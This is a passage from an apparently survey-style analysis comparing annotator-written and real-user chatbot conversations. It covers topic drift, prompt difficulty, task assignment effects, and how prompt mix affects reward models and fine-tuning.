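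This is reasonable evidence that WildChat contains most of the kinds of openings that annotators write, but not that it contains them in the same proportions. If recipe prompts made up 1% of WildChat and 30% of an annotator dataset, a model trained on WildChat might still predict them well. That difference in proportion could matter a great deal for training an assistant.

WildChat's size and many languages may also have helped. Unless the researchers equalized the amount of training text, the copy of Llama 2 trained on WildChat was given far more prompts than the copy trained on Dolly. It would also have been trained on Russian and Chinese before it was given OpenAssistant's prompts in those languages, whereas Dolly is in English.

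Developers who rely on annotators would instead want to know how well annotators' prompts predict those of real users. A useful repeat of the test would run in both directions, with equal amounts of English text and no templates. It would also include later messages, since Zhao and colleagues used only opening ones. They also used an early version of WildChat that ended in September 2023.

### Whether annotators' requests are easier

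Length is a poor measure of difficulty. Among InstructGPT's prompts, the median open question had 18 tokens and the median summarising task had 284, mostly because summarising prompts included the text to summarise. Yet "What causes inflation?" could be harder to answer well than a request to shorten a long but simple article. Anthropic's annotators wrote short messages, but their requests weren't necessarily easy.

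Zheng and colleagues came closer to measuring difficulty directly. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo score more than 50,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena from 1 to 10 for how well they would test a model's problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. To check the scores, they compared which replies visitors had preferred on a sample of 50 prompts that scored above 8 and another 50 that scored below 2. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on 52% of the high-scoring prompts but only 22% of the low-scoring ones, so the scores evidently gave some indication of which requests a stronger model handles better.

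The study scored only real users' prompts, so it can't show whether annotators' prompts are easier. It does show that real users write trivial prompts too. Meta also had models grade the difficulty of its Llama 3 training dialogues, but to favour harder examples during training, not to compare annotators with users.

A fair comparison could start with equal numbers of English opening prompts from Anthropic's data, OpenAssistant, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, excluding near-duplicates and adversarial prompts. A weaker and a stronger model would answer all of them, and judges who didn't know where the prompts came from would choose the better reply. If annotators' requests are easier, the stronger model should win less often on them. Researchers would also need to compare prompts within the same topic, such as coding or recipes, or they might mistake LMSYS-Chat-1M's larger share of programming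 for a difference in difficulty.

The models would also have to suit the period. A request that separated GPT-4 from GPT-3.5 in 2023 may be trivial for any leading model in 2026. Anthropic's annotators were using older models and may have asked for a simple packing list because the model could handle little more.

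## How topics change within a conversation

Topic drift is harder to compare than message length because no published study seems to have measured it the same way for annotators and real users. However, researchers have examined how WildChat users continue their conversations, and OpenAssistant's organisers published the rules their volunteers followed.

### What a second message can do

Suppose a user begins with "Write an email asking my landlord to fix the boiler." The next message could make any of these moves:

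- Clarify what the user meant: "I mean the one in the kitchen."
- Correct a mistake in the reply: "Her name is Mrs Khan, not Mr Khan."
- Refine the same task: "Make it firmer."
- Extend the task: "Now write a text to send if she doesn't answer."
- Start something new: "What can I cook with half a cabbage?"

Only the last of these is clearly a change of topic. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) uses a definition from earlier research, in which a shift occurs when the user's message changes the topic of the preceding turns. *Def-DTS* (2025), which describes a method for dividing dialogues by topic, has more detailed rules. Moving from pets in general to the difficulty of looking after huskies counts as developing a topic, while introducing a different topic counts as a shift even if the two are related. Under these rules, people could reasonably disagree about whether a question on tenants' rights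 is still part of the boiler conversation.

Some classifications divide the moves more finely. *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024) lists seven motives and eleven types of action in follow-up queries to a conversational search engine. The actions include removing a condition, replacing one and asking for more information. Someone who searches for hotels with a pool and then removes the pool requirement has changed the query but still wants a hotel.

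### Two ways to measure drift

One way to measure drift is to have a person or a model label each move. Another is to compare sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If $e_t$ is the embedding of a user's message number $t$, its similarity to the previous message is

$$\text{similarity}_t=\frac{e_t\cdot e_{t-1}}{\lVert e_t\rVert\,\lVert e_{t-1}\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the two messages have nearly the same meaning, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. The table applies both methods to an invented conversation. The similarity scores are also invented, so a real embedding model might give different ones.

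| User's message | Label, given the whole conversation | Label, given only the first request | Similarity to previous message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an email asking my landlord to fix the boiler. | – | – | – |
| Firmer, please. This is the third time. | Refine | Refine | 0.18 |
| How long can she leave us without hot water? | Extend | New | 0.24 |
| How long can I leave cooked rice in the fridge? | New | New | 0.45 |

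A labeler who reads the whole conversation finds one new topic in the three follow-ups. Another who compares each message only with the first request might find two, because a legal question doesn't look much like a request for an email. A researcher who uses embeddings and counts any similarity below 0.3 as drift also finds two changes, but the wrong ones. "Firmer, please" has little in common with the first message when read alone, while the rice question is worded similarly to the hot-water question.

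Including the assistant's replies in the comparison would help with short follow-ups, since the draft email would mention the boiler. But if the assistant drifted off topic, researchers might wrongly attribute the change to the user.

Labels can also miss a purpose that the user never states. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WildChat in which a user asks how to start a conversation with a girl they like, then writes "teach me speak english". The researchers treat this as a complete change of topic. They may be right, but the user might need English to talk to her.

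Embeddings can also show how much conversations differ from one another, as distinct from how much each one drifts. Jin, Xu and colleagues sampled 500 examples from each of three datasets and calculated the average distance between examples within each dataset. A higher number means more variety. WildChat scored 0.865, Anthropic's annotator data 0.751 and HelpSteer2, another dataset with annotators' judgements, 0.848. Anthropic's annotators could have covered a narrow range of subjects overall but still switched between them often within each conversation.

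### Why an annotator might change the subject

An annotator who gets a good email to a landlord after two messages, but has to write four, must think of two more. LaMDA's crowdworkers had to extend their conversations much further, to at least 14 turns. A required length could lead annotators to change topics, or to ask for a long series of small variations, such as a shorter email, then a politer one, then one in Spanish.

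Asking workers for variety makes them more likely to change subject during a conversation. Anthropic decided which workers to keep partly by how varied their dialogues were. Workers could vary them by choosing a different subject for each conversation or by changing subject within one. Changing subject within a conversation might seem safer to someone who has been told not to repeat themselves and has just asked for three versions of an email.

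Annotators may also have no real task outside the chat to guide their next message. A real user who has pasted in their own cover letter can check each reply against it and notice that the model has left out a job, but an annotator who invented the letter may never notice. The easiest place for the annotator to find an idea is then the latest reply, so a passing mention of Madrid in the letter could lead to a question about where to eat there.

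### OpenAssistant's composite users

OpenAssistant divided each conversation into separate tasks, so volunteers didn't normally hold a whole conversation. They chose a type of task or got one at random. They could write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, reply as the "prompter" (the user), label messages or rank replies. Kilcher and colleagues explain that dividing the tasks kept the work usable when volunteers left. The division also meant that one person could ask for the boiler email, another could write it, and a third could ask for a firmer version. People wrote most of the assistant's messages too, since only about 5% of all messages were synthetic.

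OpenAssistant stored each opening prompt and its branching replies as a tree. The target in the published settings, which changed during collection, was nine messages per tree. One arrangement that fits is an opening prompt, two assistant replies, one user message after each reply, and two more assistant replies to each of those messages. Each branch would then contain only two user messages. The maximum depth allowed no more than three, so a conversation could change topic only once or twice.

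The project gave volunteers somewhat mixed advice about changing topics. For replies as the prompter, it emphasised diversity and didn't set strict quality requirements. Volunteers could ask for clarification, change the original aim, ask a follow-up question or change the direction of the conversation "altogether".

The general guidelines encouraged more continuity. They told volunteers to consider the earlier messages, try to build on the topic and ask a sensible follow-up. Volunteers who changed the topic were supposed to introduce the change, perhaps by writing "On another subject", though real users can type their next question without any introduction.

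OpenAssistant's other rules probably made the follow-ups tidier than real ones. Volunteers were supposed to avoid typos, unclear requests and prompts similar to their own earlier ones. One WildChat user who had asked for a 2000-word essay complained, "i said 2000 + word", although the original request had no plus sign. A careful OpenAssistant volunteer would have corrected the grammar and might have noticed the discrepancy.

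The guidelines asked for questions that reflected real needs, but a volunteer who continued somebody else's conversation knew only what the earlier messages said. In a conversation about a dispute with a landlord, for example, they couldn't know whether the landlord had ignored earlier emails. If they made up an answer, it might contradict the first volunteer's situation. The user in the resulting dialogue is therefore sometimes a composite of two or three people, with no single goal throughout.

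It's unclear how common such users are. The same volunteer could perhaps take more than one task in a conversation, and a volunteer who followed the guidelines could continue another person's request naturally. Kilcher and colleagues don't report how often volunteers changed the subject.

### How real users continue

Most conversations in the public logs are too short for the topic to drift. Zhao and colleagues found that only 3.7% of WildChat conversations have more than ten turns, although about 41% have more than one. Jin and colleagues report in *ThoughtTrace* that over 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations consist of a single question and reply.

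The logs can also hide changes of subject. WildChat's service sent the earlier messages along with each new one, and Zhao and colleagues used this history, together with IP addresses and browser details, to group turns into conversations. Someone who starts a new chat for each task therefore appears in the log as several short conversations, each on a single topic.

Jin, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify follow-ups in WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Their figures imply that, excluding opening messages, 55% of follow-ups were new requests, 36% tried the same task again with some feedback, 7% repeated the task without feedback, and 2% expressed praise or satisfaction.

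The 55% almost certainly overstates how often people changed topic, because the "new" category includes substantial rewordings and significantly different variations of the first task. For example, one user asks how to say "I am also a kid" in Viennese dialect, then asks for another phrase in the same dialect. Another user says "hi" and then asks for a poem about AI, so their first real request counts as new. GPT-4o also saw only the opening request and the message it was classifying, so it could miss a gradual development in between.

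Long conversations seem to stay closer to the original task. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were further attempts with feedback. But people whose task needs a lot of revision are more likely to get that far, so this doesn't show that a typical user becomes more focused. That category also includes some extensions, such as a question about how different social classes in a fictional world view wearing hoods.

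In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) separated new requests from variations. They removed templates and non-English conversations, then had a model label the rest. A conversation can appear in more than one row of the table.

| Share of conversations containing | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A completely new request | 14.2% | 16.7% | 15.7% |
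| A retry or revision of an earlier task | 19.5% | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| A variation on an earlier task | 26.9% | 17.6% | 35.4% |
| An extension of an earlier task | 30.2% | 22.4% | 60.5% |

Real users in these datasets extended a task more often than they started an unrelated one. The percentages appear to include conversations with only one turn, which can't contain a follow-up. If about 41% of the WildChat sample had more than one turn, as in the full log, roughly a third of those conversations contained a completely new request. That is much lower than 55%, but still too common for a change of subject to be good evidence that an annotator wrote the conversation.

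The ratio of new requests to extensions was higher in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in WildChat. Many LMSYS-Chat-1M users were testing models, as *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also notes, and a tester can move on once a question has served its purpose.

Real users also continue because a reply has disappointed them. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied English WildChat conversations with at least three turns and at least one sign of dissatisfaction. Among the five most common combinations of subject and aim, the prompt just before the user showed dissatisfaction came earliest when people wanted software created (on average, user message 2.2) and latest when they wanted information about technology (3.5).

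The researchers then had models rewrite these prompts using the earlier conversation, and compared replies to the new versions with the original replies. GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the new replies from GPT-4o in 78% of cases from conversations with fewer than five turns and 83% from longer ones. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 68% and 81%. Two of the other three models also did better in longer conversations, while the smallest did worse.

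These results suggest that a real user's earlier messages often contain clues about what they still want. The same experiment on OpenAssistant's dialogues might help identify composite users, because a model should learn less from one volunteer's messages about what the next volunteer wants. OpenAssistant's conversations are very short, though, so any effect might be hard to detect.

### The closest comparison with annotators

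Using only the users' messages, Suh and Chang's classifier distinguished Anthropic's annotator data from six other datasets unusually well, correctly identifying 86% of Anthropic's conversations. However, they didn't label how the annotators continued their conversations. In a separate test on WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, accuracy was 68.8% with opening messages alone and rose only to 72.5% with follow-ups. Follow-ups may help more when one of the datasets comes from annotators, but this test included only real users.

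In *Amulet*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) compared successive messages from annotators and real users, but they measured dialog acts instead of topics. A dialog act is what a message does, such as asking a question, giving an instruction or thanking someone. The researchers used Anthropic's helpfulness data and WildFeedback, a dataset built from WildChat conversations, and included only conversations with at least four user messages.

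GPT-4o labelled each message's function, such as a question or a request, and its dimension, the part of the conversation it dealt with, such as the task or social courtesies. The function changed between successive user messages 79–80% of the time in Anthropic's data and 56% in WildFeedback. The dimension changed 34% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14% in WildFeedback.

Annotators' messages therefore varied more in their acts, such as asking, answering or thanking, but their topics didn't necessarily change more. In one example in *Amulet*, a person who has found a baby bird asks what to do, answers the assistant's question, thanks it and asks what comes next. The acts keep changing, but the whole conversation is about the bird. Conversely, someone could ask for the capital of Japan and then the boiling point of water, which changes the topic but not the act.

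The labels are also unreliable. Ramnath and colleagues checked 194 turns and found 84% of the labels correct. When GPT-4o labelled the conversations a second time, it changed the function label on 28% of turns in Anthropic's main set and 25% in WildFeedback. These errors probably make both groups look more changeable than they are, but the error rates are too similar to explain the whole gap.

The models may explain some of this. The function of the assistant's messages changed from one to the next 79% of the time in Anthropic's data, but only 49% of the time in WildFeedback. In the baby-bird conversation, the assistant asks whether the person knows how to use a phone, and the person replies, "Yes, I do," as a real user might well have done.

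## Experiments that vary the instruction or the person's motive

Anthropic's annotators and WildChat's users talked to different models, on different websites, in different years, and any of these could explain why their dialogues differ. Some researchers have kept more of these conditions constant, either by giving the same people several kinds of instruction or by having recruits and real users try the same system. Many of these experiments are small, and some involve web searches or telephone calls, but they generally suggest that people behave differently when somebody else sets the task.

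### Three instructions for the same people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, and 1,396 of them chatted with language models in late 2023. It asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them or represented their values, and two about something controversial in their community, culture or country. Participants picked the type of conversation before writing their opening prompt.

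The researchers sorted the openings into 22 topics, and the instruction strongly affected which topics participants chose. When participants could ask about anything, they more often chose popular culture, recipes or travel. The values instruction produced more prompts about relationships, job searches and religion, and the controversy instruction produced more about abortion, gender and the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Climate change was the only topic that didn't depend significantly on the instruction.

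Participants' backgrounds mattered too, though less consistently. After controlling for the type of conversation, 11% of the links tested between topics and personal characteristics were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for instance, and people born in the United States asked more about abortion than those from any other region. But people of different backgrounds often wrote nearly the same prompt. One group of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

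Even the free conversations are not a sample of what these people would normally ask. Everyone had just completed a survey about their values and how an AI should behave, and the researchers asked for conversations of 2 to 10 turns. They also told the models to keep replies under about 50 words, which would discourage anyone who wanted an essay or a program.

The survey allows a rough check on this. Of the people who had used language models, 37% said they used them for professional work and 27% for programming help. Yet none of the 22 topics is about programming, and the closest to professional work is job searches. Some prompts about work or programming may be among the roughly 30% that fitted no topic. Even so, participants seem to have left out many of their real uses for a chatbot when a researcher asked them for a conversation about anything.

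### A month of daily conversations

PRISM's participants each tried all three instructions. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a trial run with OpenAI that instead randomly assigned each of 981 people to one kind of conversation for 28 days. Everyone had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. One group received a personal topic each day, another a non-personal topic, and a third could discuss whatever they liked.

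Emotional support made up 43.1% of the personal group's use, 9.6% of the open-ended group's and almost none of the non-personal group's. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so the daily topics probably caused most of this difference, rather than differences between the people. A developer who collected only the personal conversations would greatly overestimate how often people seek emotional support from a chatbot.

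Even the open-ended figure is about three times the roughly 3% that Shi and colleagues cite from industry reports on general-purpose chatbots. The two figures may use different definitions of emotional support. Participants had also answered a survey about whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI, which could have made them think of such issues.

The required five minutes also seems to have influenced how long people talked. According to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which covers the same trial, the open-ended group averaged 6.02 minutes a day, the personal group 5.12 and the non-personal group 4.92. People who chose their own subjects talked for longer, but all three averages were close to the minimum. Many participants may have stopped when they had done enough for the study, whether or not they had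 finished with the subject.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) covers over 3 million conversations from OpenAI's ordinary customers and 31,857 from the trial. The two sets allow a closer comparison than WildChat and Anthropic's data, because both groups used the same company's assistant. But the trial's participants had a daily quota, and the researchers decided whether they could type or speak, so a difference between the groups wouldn't be due to motive alone.

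*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compares transcripts donated by real users of two companion chatbots, Replika and Character.AI, with 386 transcripts from 110 study participants, who talked weekly to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The researchers warn that the two sets differ in how they were collected, who took part and which platform people used. They also cut the donated transcripts from 553 to 145, removing very short ones and roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity. This suited their study of vulnerable conversations, but it removed much of what the real users had been doing.

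### How examples narrow what people write

Even a couple of examples in the instructions can affect what annotators write. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets of questions and other short texts that crowdworkers had written to test language models. In each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the examples given to workers, such as "What is the name". On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and 61% of the texts workers wrote.

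This doesn't prove that workers copied the examples, because some patterns suit the task. "How long" is an obvious way to begin a question about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment in which graduate students wrote questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples.

| Questions about | Dominant pattern | Share with examples | Share without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
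| How long events last | "How long" | 68% | 38% |
| Whom or what a passage refers to | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

The students used "how long" fairly often even without seeing it in an example, but the examples made it much more common. The examples also reduced the number of different patterns students used for the questions about duration from 10 to 4.

The experiment had ten participants, all students of language processing, and some may have guessed its purpose. They also wrote single questions, while an annotator chatting with an assistant has more freedom. Still, the experiment gives some reason to suspect that Anthropic's worked examples about a new dog and cheap flights influenced its annotators' requests. Anthropic could have tested this by giving half the annotators different examples.

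Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each annotator a different random selection from a growing pool of varied examples. Annotators might still copy the examples they saw, but they wouldn't all copy the same ones.

### Habits that identify the writer

Changing the examples won't remove annotators' personal habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested whether BERT, an early language model, could recognise who wrote a question or sentence. For each of three datasets, the model had to pick one of the five most prolific annotators or answer "somebody else".

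The F1 score measures how well the model identified each person's examples. It is 1 if the model finds all of them and never attributes anyone else's to that person. In CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, the model scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five annotators. It scored 0.8 for the person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Its scores were all below 0.5 on MNLI, a far larger dataset in which 380 people wrote sentences and the work was spread more evenly.

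Geva and colleagues also checked whether these habits affected a model's answers. They trained models without one annotator's examples and tested them on that person's questions. They then moved 10–30% of those questions into the training data, removing other examples to keep its size the same. Accuracy on the person's remaining questions rose by 10–20 percentage points in CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, but hardly changed in MNLI. Evidently, the questions in the first two datasets had been hard partly because the model hadn't learned the writer's habits.

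Some of what looked like annotators' habits may have been the subjects they wrote about. Annotators wrote OpenBookQA's questions from facts they were given, and CommonsenseQA's from pairs of concepts. If one person received several related facts, the model could have recognised that person by the facts as well as the style. When annotators can chat about anything, they also choose the subject, which could make their dialogues even easier to recognise. Researchers could test this on assistant data that gives each writer an anonymous ID, as PRISM does.

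### Recruits and real callers on one system

Ai and colleagues' bus timetable study was an early direct comparison of recruits with real users. Both groups called the same version of the system, and the recruits succeeded more often even though one of their three assigned journeys required a change of bus, which the system wasn't designed to handle. Weekday and weekend callers didn't differ significantly, so ordinary variation between days is unlikely to explain why the recruits behaved differently. Their surroundings probably explain some of the difference, since 20% of the public's opening turns contained only background noise, compared with 2% of the recruits'. The study therefore shows the combined effect of a different motive, an assigned journey and a quiet room.

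*Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, a later project on the same bus service, showed why this matters to developers. Black, Burger and colleagues first had speech researchers test four systems using assigned journeys, then let the public call the three most stable ones during July and August 2010. The table shows how often callers got a correct answer.

| System | Researchers with assigned journeys | Public callers |
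|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| System 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% |
| System 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% |

A developer who relied on the researchers' calls would have picked System 3, but System 4 worked better for the public. Black and colleagues attribute much of this difference to speech recognition. System 3's word error rate rose from 27.9% in the researchers' calls to 42.5% in the public's, while System 4's rose only from 27.5% to 35.7%. System 4 asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably made the public's answers easier to recognise.

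The researchers also stayed on the line longer with every system, as Ai and colleagues' recruits had. But most of the researchers didn't know Pittsburgh, and they usually called from quieter places and had professional experience of such systems, so the change in ranking can't be attributed to motive alone. It is still a useful warning for anyone who uses annotators' preferences to choose between two assistants.

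### Assigned and self-chosen searches

Google ran a larger experiment in which the same people did both assigned and self-chosen searches. In the autumn of 2005, Russell and Grimes had about 400 paid participants search the web from their usual computers, mostly at home (*Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*). The assigned tasks included finding things such as the nearest branch of a supermarket. For the self-chosen task, participants had to think of something they were "genuinely interested in finding or learning about" and write down what they hoped to do with it.

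| Average per task | Assigned | Self-chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 154 seconds | 287 seconds |
| Different queries | 1.83 | 1.36 |
| Follow-up queries that shared words with an earlier one | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Uses of the back button | 1.5 | 3.08 |

People spent nearly twice as long on their own tasks as on assigned ones, but typed fewer queries. They browsed more and returned more often to the same page of results. Russell and Grimes suggest that participants cared more about their own tasks and worked out what would satisfy them as they went. Their own goals were also vaguer. One person wanted to "find a leather jacket", while one assigned task was to find a man's watch for under $200 as a present.

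The assigned tasks therefore gave people words to search for and a clear point at which to stop. An annotator given a detailed scenario may similarly write a more complete prompt than a real user would. Counting queries alone would also have been misleading, because people typed less in the tasks they were more involved in. An annotator may likewise care about the answer even when the chat is short.

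The comparison has two main weaknesses. First, the self-chosen tasks were general web searches, while the assigned ones that Russell and Grimes kept in their analysis were searches for local information, products or pictures. Some of the difference may come from the type of search, although people's own tasks took longer on average than each of the three assigned types. Second, participants had to think of an interest when the software prompted them, so their ordinary searches might differ from both kinds of task.

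### When people have no task to bring

Asking people to bring their own task works only if they have one. For *Task Supportive and Personalized Human-Large Language Model Interaction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited eight university students and eight MTurk crowdworkers, offering both groups the same pay. They asked everyone to plan a short, a medium and a long task of their own, then carry them out over five days on a website that resembled ChatGPT and also suggested prompts.

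The students mostly had recognisable purposes, such as fixing a program, checking grammar or revising a CV. The workers entered topics such as "JK", "learning" and "developing", and mainly said they wanted a casual conversation. The website's suggestions then turned "JK" into a conversation about J.K. Rowling and "learning" into one about online learning platforms.

The reported averages imply that about 95% of the workers' prompts and about 12% of the students' came from these suggestions. Tasks that workers had expected to last at least three hours ended after 33 minutes on average. Yet workers rated their satisfaction at 4.2 or more out of 5 for tasks of every length, while students were less satisfied with their long tasks. A developer who looked only at the ratings could not tell that the workers' conversations had so little purpose.

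Wang and colleagues describe the workers as hurried and more concerned with payment than with the study. But they point out that crowdworkers usually get straightforward jobs with instructions, so they may find it unexpectedly difficult to invent their own task. The groups differed in other ways too. Several students studied computer science and had programs to write, and all three students interviewed were enthusiastic about the study.

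With only 16 participants, the study is too small to show that crowdworkers generally behave like this. Six people completed the tasks they had planned, three from each group. The suggestions may also have made the problem look worse, because people with nothing to ask could accept one, whereas on an ordinary chat page they would have had to write something themselves.

### Helping people choose and prepare

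Researchers can give crowdworkers more help than a blank page. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, wanted realistic conversations about mathematics and writing so that they could test user simulators. They concluded that giving people random problems or topics led to "shallow, generic interactions", and designed a process with three steps:

1. The researchers prepared 1,000 fairly difficult mathematics problems and a list of topics for emails, stories and blog posts.
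2. Participants chose a problem or topic that interested them, or supplied their own writing topic. Writers then answered at least six preparatory questions about what they wanted to say, while mathematics participants could try the first steps on a scratch pad.
3. Participants worked with an assistant and then rated it.

The researchers paid 107 MTurk workers $20 an hour and collected 909 conversations. These averaged 7.8 turns for mathematics and 6.9 for writing, and took over 20 minutes. They were far longer than typical conversations in the public logs, so crowdworkers can evidently stay with a task under the right conditions.

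It isn't clear how much of this came from choosing the task. Everyone in the dataset went through the same process, and the hourly wage, the preparation and the demanding tasks could all have lengthened the conversations. A fair test would assign half the workers a random topic and let the other half choose, with the same pay and preparation.

Preparation may be as important as choice. Someone who has already decided what a letter to their sister should include can notice when the assistant leaves something out, even if they don't plan to send it. This partly solves the problem of annotators having nothing to check a reply against. But GPT-4o wrote the preparatory questions, which may have nudged people towards similar details. A person who picks a competition problem because it looks interesting is also in a different position from a student whose homework is due tomorrow.

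People who chose the same task sometimes had different results and rated the interaction differently. In 35% of the 34 pairs of participants who tried the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't. In 42% of 186 similar pairs for writing, the two people's ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of 10. Letting people choose from a list can therefore produce varied conversations, even though the researchers still control which requests are on it.

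### How much of the gap people's own tasks can close

Letting annotators bring their own tasks probably removes only part of the difference between them and real users. It should help most with requests that would otherwise come from an example or a scenario. It should also make annotators care more about the answer, as Russell and Grimes's participants seem to have done. But it can't ensure that an annotator needs help when a company wants a conversation.

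An annotator also has a limited number of real needs. Suppose an annotator has ten reasons a week to ask a chatbot for help, and the job requires four conversations an hour for 20 hours. Even if the annotator saves every real request for work, 70 of the week's 80 conversations must start from something other than a real need. If 80 annotators contributed one conversation each, all of them could bring a real request. PRISM's participants averaged fewer than six conversations each, far fewer than Anthropic's most prolific workers.

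Developers could therefore recruit more people, collect fewer dialogues from each, and pay them for their time even when they have nothing to ask the assistant. This would be more expensive to organise, and people would still leave out tasks they didn't want a company to see.

The studies of self-chosen tasks don't compare what people bring to a study with what the same people ask an assistant on their own, which would be the most useful comparison. Researchers could recruit people who already use one assistant and, with their permission, record a few weeks of ordinary conversations. They could then randomly ask some to complete assigned tasks and others to bring their own, with the same assistant and the same pay for everyone. If the self-chosen tasks resembled people's earlier conversations much more closely than the assigned ones did, developers would have good reason to ask for self-chosen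 tasks. Any remaining difference between the self-chosen tasks and the earlier conversations would show how much people change their requests because they are in a study.

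## What happens when models are trained on each kind of prompt

Researchers don't seem to have trained two otherwise identical assistants, one on annotators' prompts and one on real users'. Most published comparisons also change the replies, the judgements or the training method, any of which can easily matter more than the prompts. The clearest evidence that the user's side of a conversation affects training comes from a 2026 experiment with simulated users.

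### How the mix of prompts can decide a habit

Without the penalty for straying from the starting model, the earlier formula for reinforcement learning reduces to an average reward:

$$J(\pi)=E_{x\sim D}\,E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $r$ scores the reply $y$ that the assistant $\pi$ writes to prompt $x$.

Suppose $D$ contains only short questions, such as how long to boil an egg, and vague long tasks, such as planning a parent's move into a care home. The assistant can answer at once or first ask what the user needs. The rewards in this table are invented.

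| Habit | Reward on short questions | Reward on vague long tasks | Average if 80% are short | Average if 40% are short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Ask first | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Choose according to the request | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

If the assistant can learn only one fixed habit, training on the first mix favours answering at once and training on the second favours asking. The favoured habit switches when about 57% of the prompts are short questions. A developer whose annotators mostly ask short questions could therefore end up with an assistant that starts planning the care-home move without asking questions first.

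But an assistant that can tell short questions from long tasks does best by answering the questions and asking for details about the tasks, whatever the proportions in its training data. Current models can easily make this distinction, so a skewed mix of prompts doesn't automatically teach them to treat both kinds the same way.

The mix of prompts can still matter in other ways. If $D$ has no vague long tasks, training never rewards the assistant for asking clarifying questions about them, and it has to generalise from other kinds of request. Some habits also spread from one kind of request to another. For example, if annotators prefer detailed replies when the prompt asks for an essay, the assistant may also give long-winded answers to simple questions. A reward model may also score replies wrongly when it has seen few similar requests, and reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant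 towards the replies it overrates.

### Reward models on unfamiliar data

Meta's Llama 2 report has early figures on how well reward models transfer between datasets. OpenAssistant's reward model picked the reply that annotators had preferred 67.7% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness data but only 53.8% on Meta's, compared with 50% for guessing.

Meta's pairs of replies were probably harder to judge than Anthropic's, so the lower score of OpenAssistant's reward model on Meta's data may not mean that it fails on unfamiliar prompts. Meta's own helpfulness reward model also did worse on Meta's data (63.2%) than on Anthropic's (72.0%), despite having trained mainly on Meta's. Its score fell by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for OpenAssistant's model.

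The paired replies in Meta's data were often close in quality. When annotators had marked one reply as significantly better, Meta's reward model scored that reply higher 80.7% of the time. When they had marked it as negligibly better or were unsure, agreement fell to 54.7%. Anthropic's data was also public, so OpenAssistant's model may have trained on some of it, while Meta kept its own data private. Annotators wrote the prompts in both datasets, so the comparison doesn't test how either model would perform with real users.

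*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which were unreleased messages from real WildChat users. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which mostly reused prompts from existing tests.

The new test was also harder because it usually has one right reply and three wrong ones, while in the original a reward model only had to pick the better of two. Suppose a reward model scores the right reply above any given wrong one 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would then score the right reply above all three wrong ones only $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of the time. The change of format could therefore explain most of a 20-point drop, even if the prompts stayed the same.

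The researchers also chose prompts for their quality and altered some of them, for instance by adding a requirement to answer without the letter "u". The resulting set is a good test of reward models, but it isn't a sample of what WildChat's users wanted.

In another experiment, closer to what happens in training, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same assistant by reinforcement learning. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model had learned only from the Skywork collection but the assistant trained on prompts from another, Tulu 3. This could be because reward models make more mistakes on unfamiliar prompts, but the two collections also differ in their replies and judgements, so the prompts may not be the cause. Performance dropped even more when the assistant and the reward model were built on different language models.

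### Fine-tuning on logs

In 2023 and 2024, researchers mainly tested the public logs by fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the replies in a dataset. WildChat fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on its log and compared the result with Llama 2 Chat, Meta's assistant of the same size. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers to 80 two-part questions out of 10, the WildChat model scored 6.35 and Llama 2 Chat 6.26. The WildChat model did better on the first part (6.80 against 6.41) but worse on the follow-up (5.90 against 6.12).

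The two models' training differed in more than the prompts, so the WildChat model's narrow win over Meta's assistant is not clear evidence that real users' prompts are better. The WildChat model learned to imitate replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both much stronger than Llama 2. Meta trained its assistant on example answers and then on more than a million comparisons made by its annotators.

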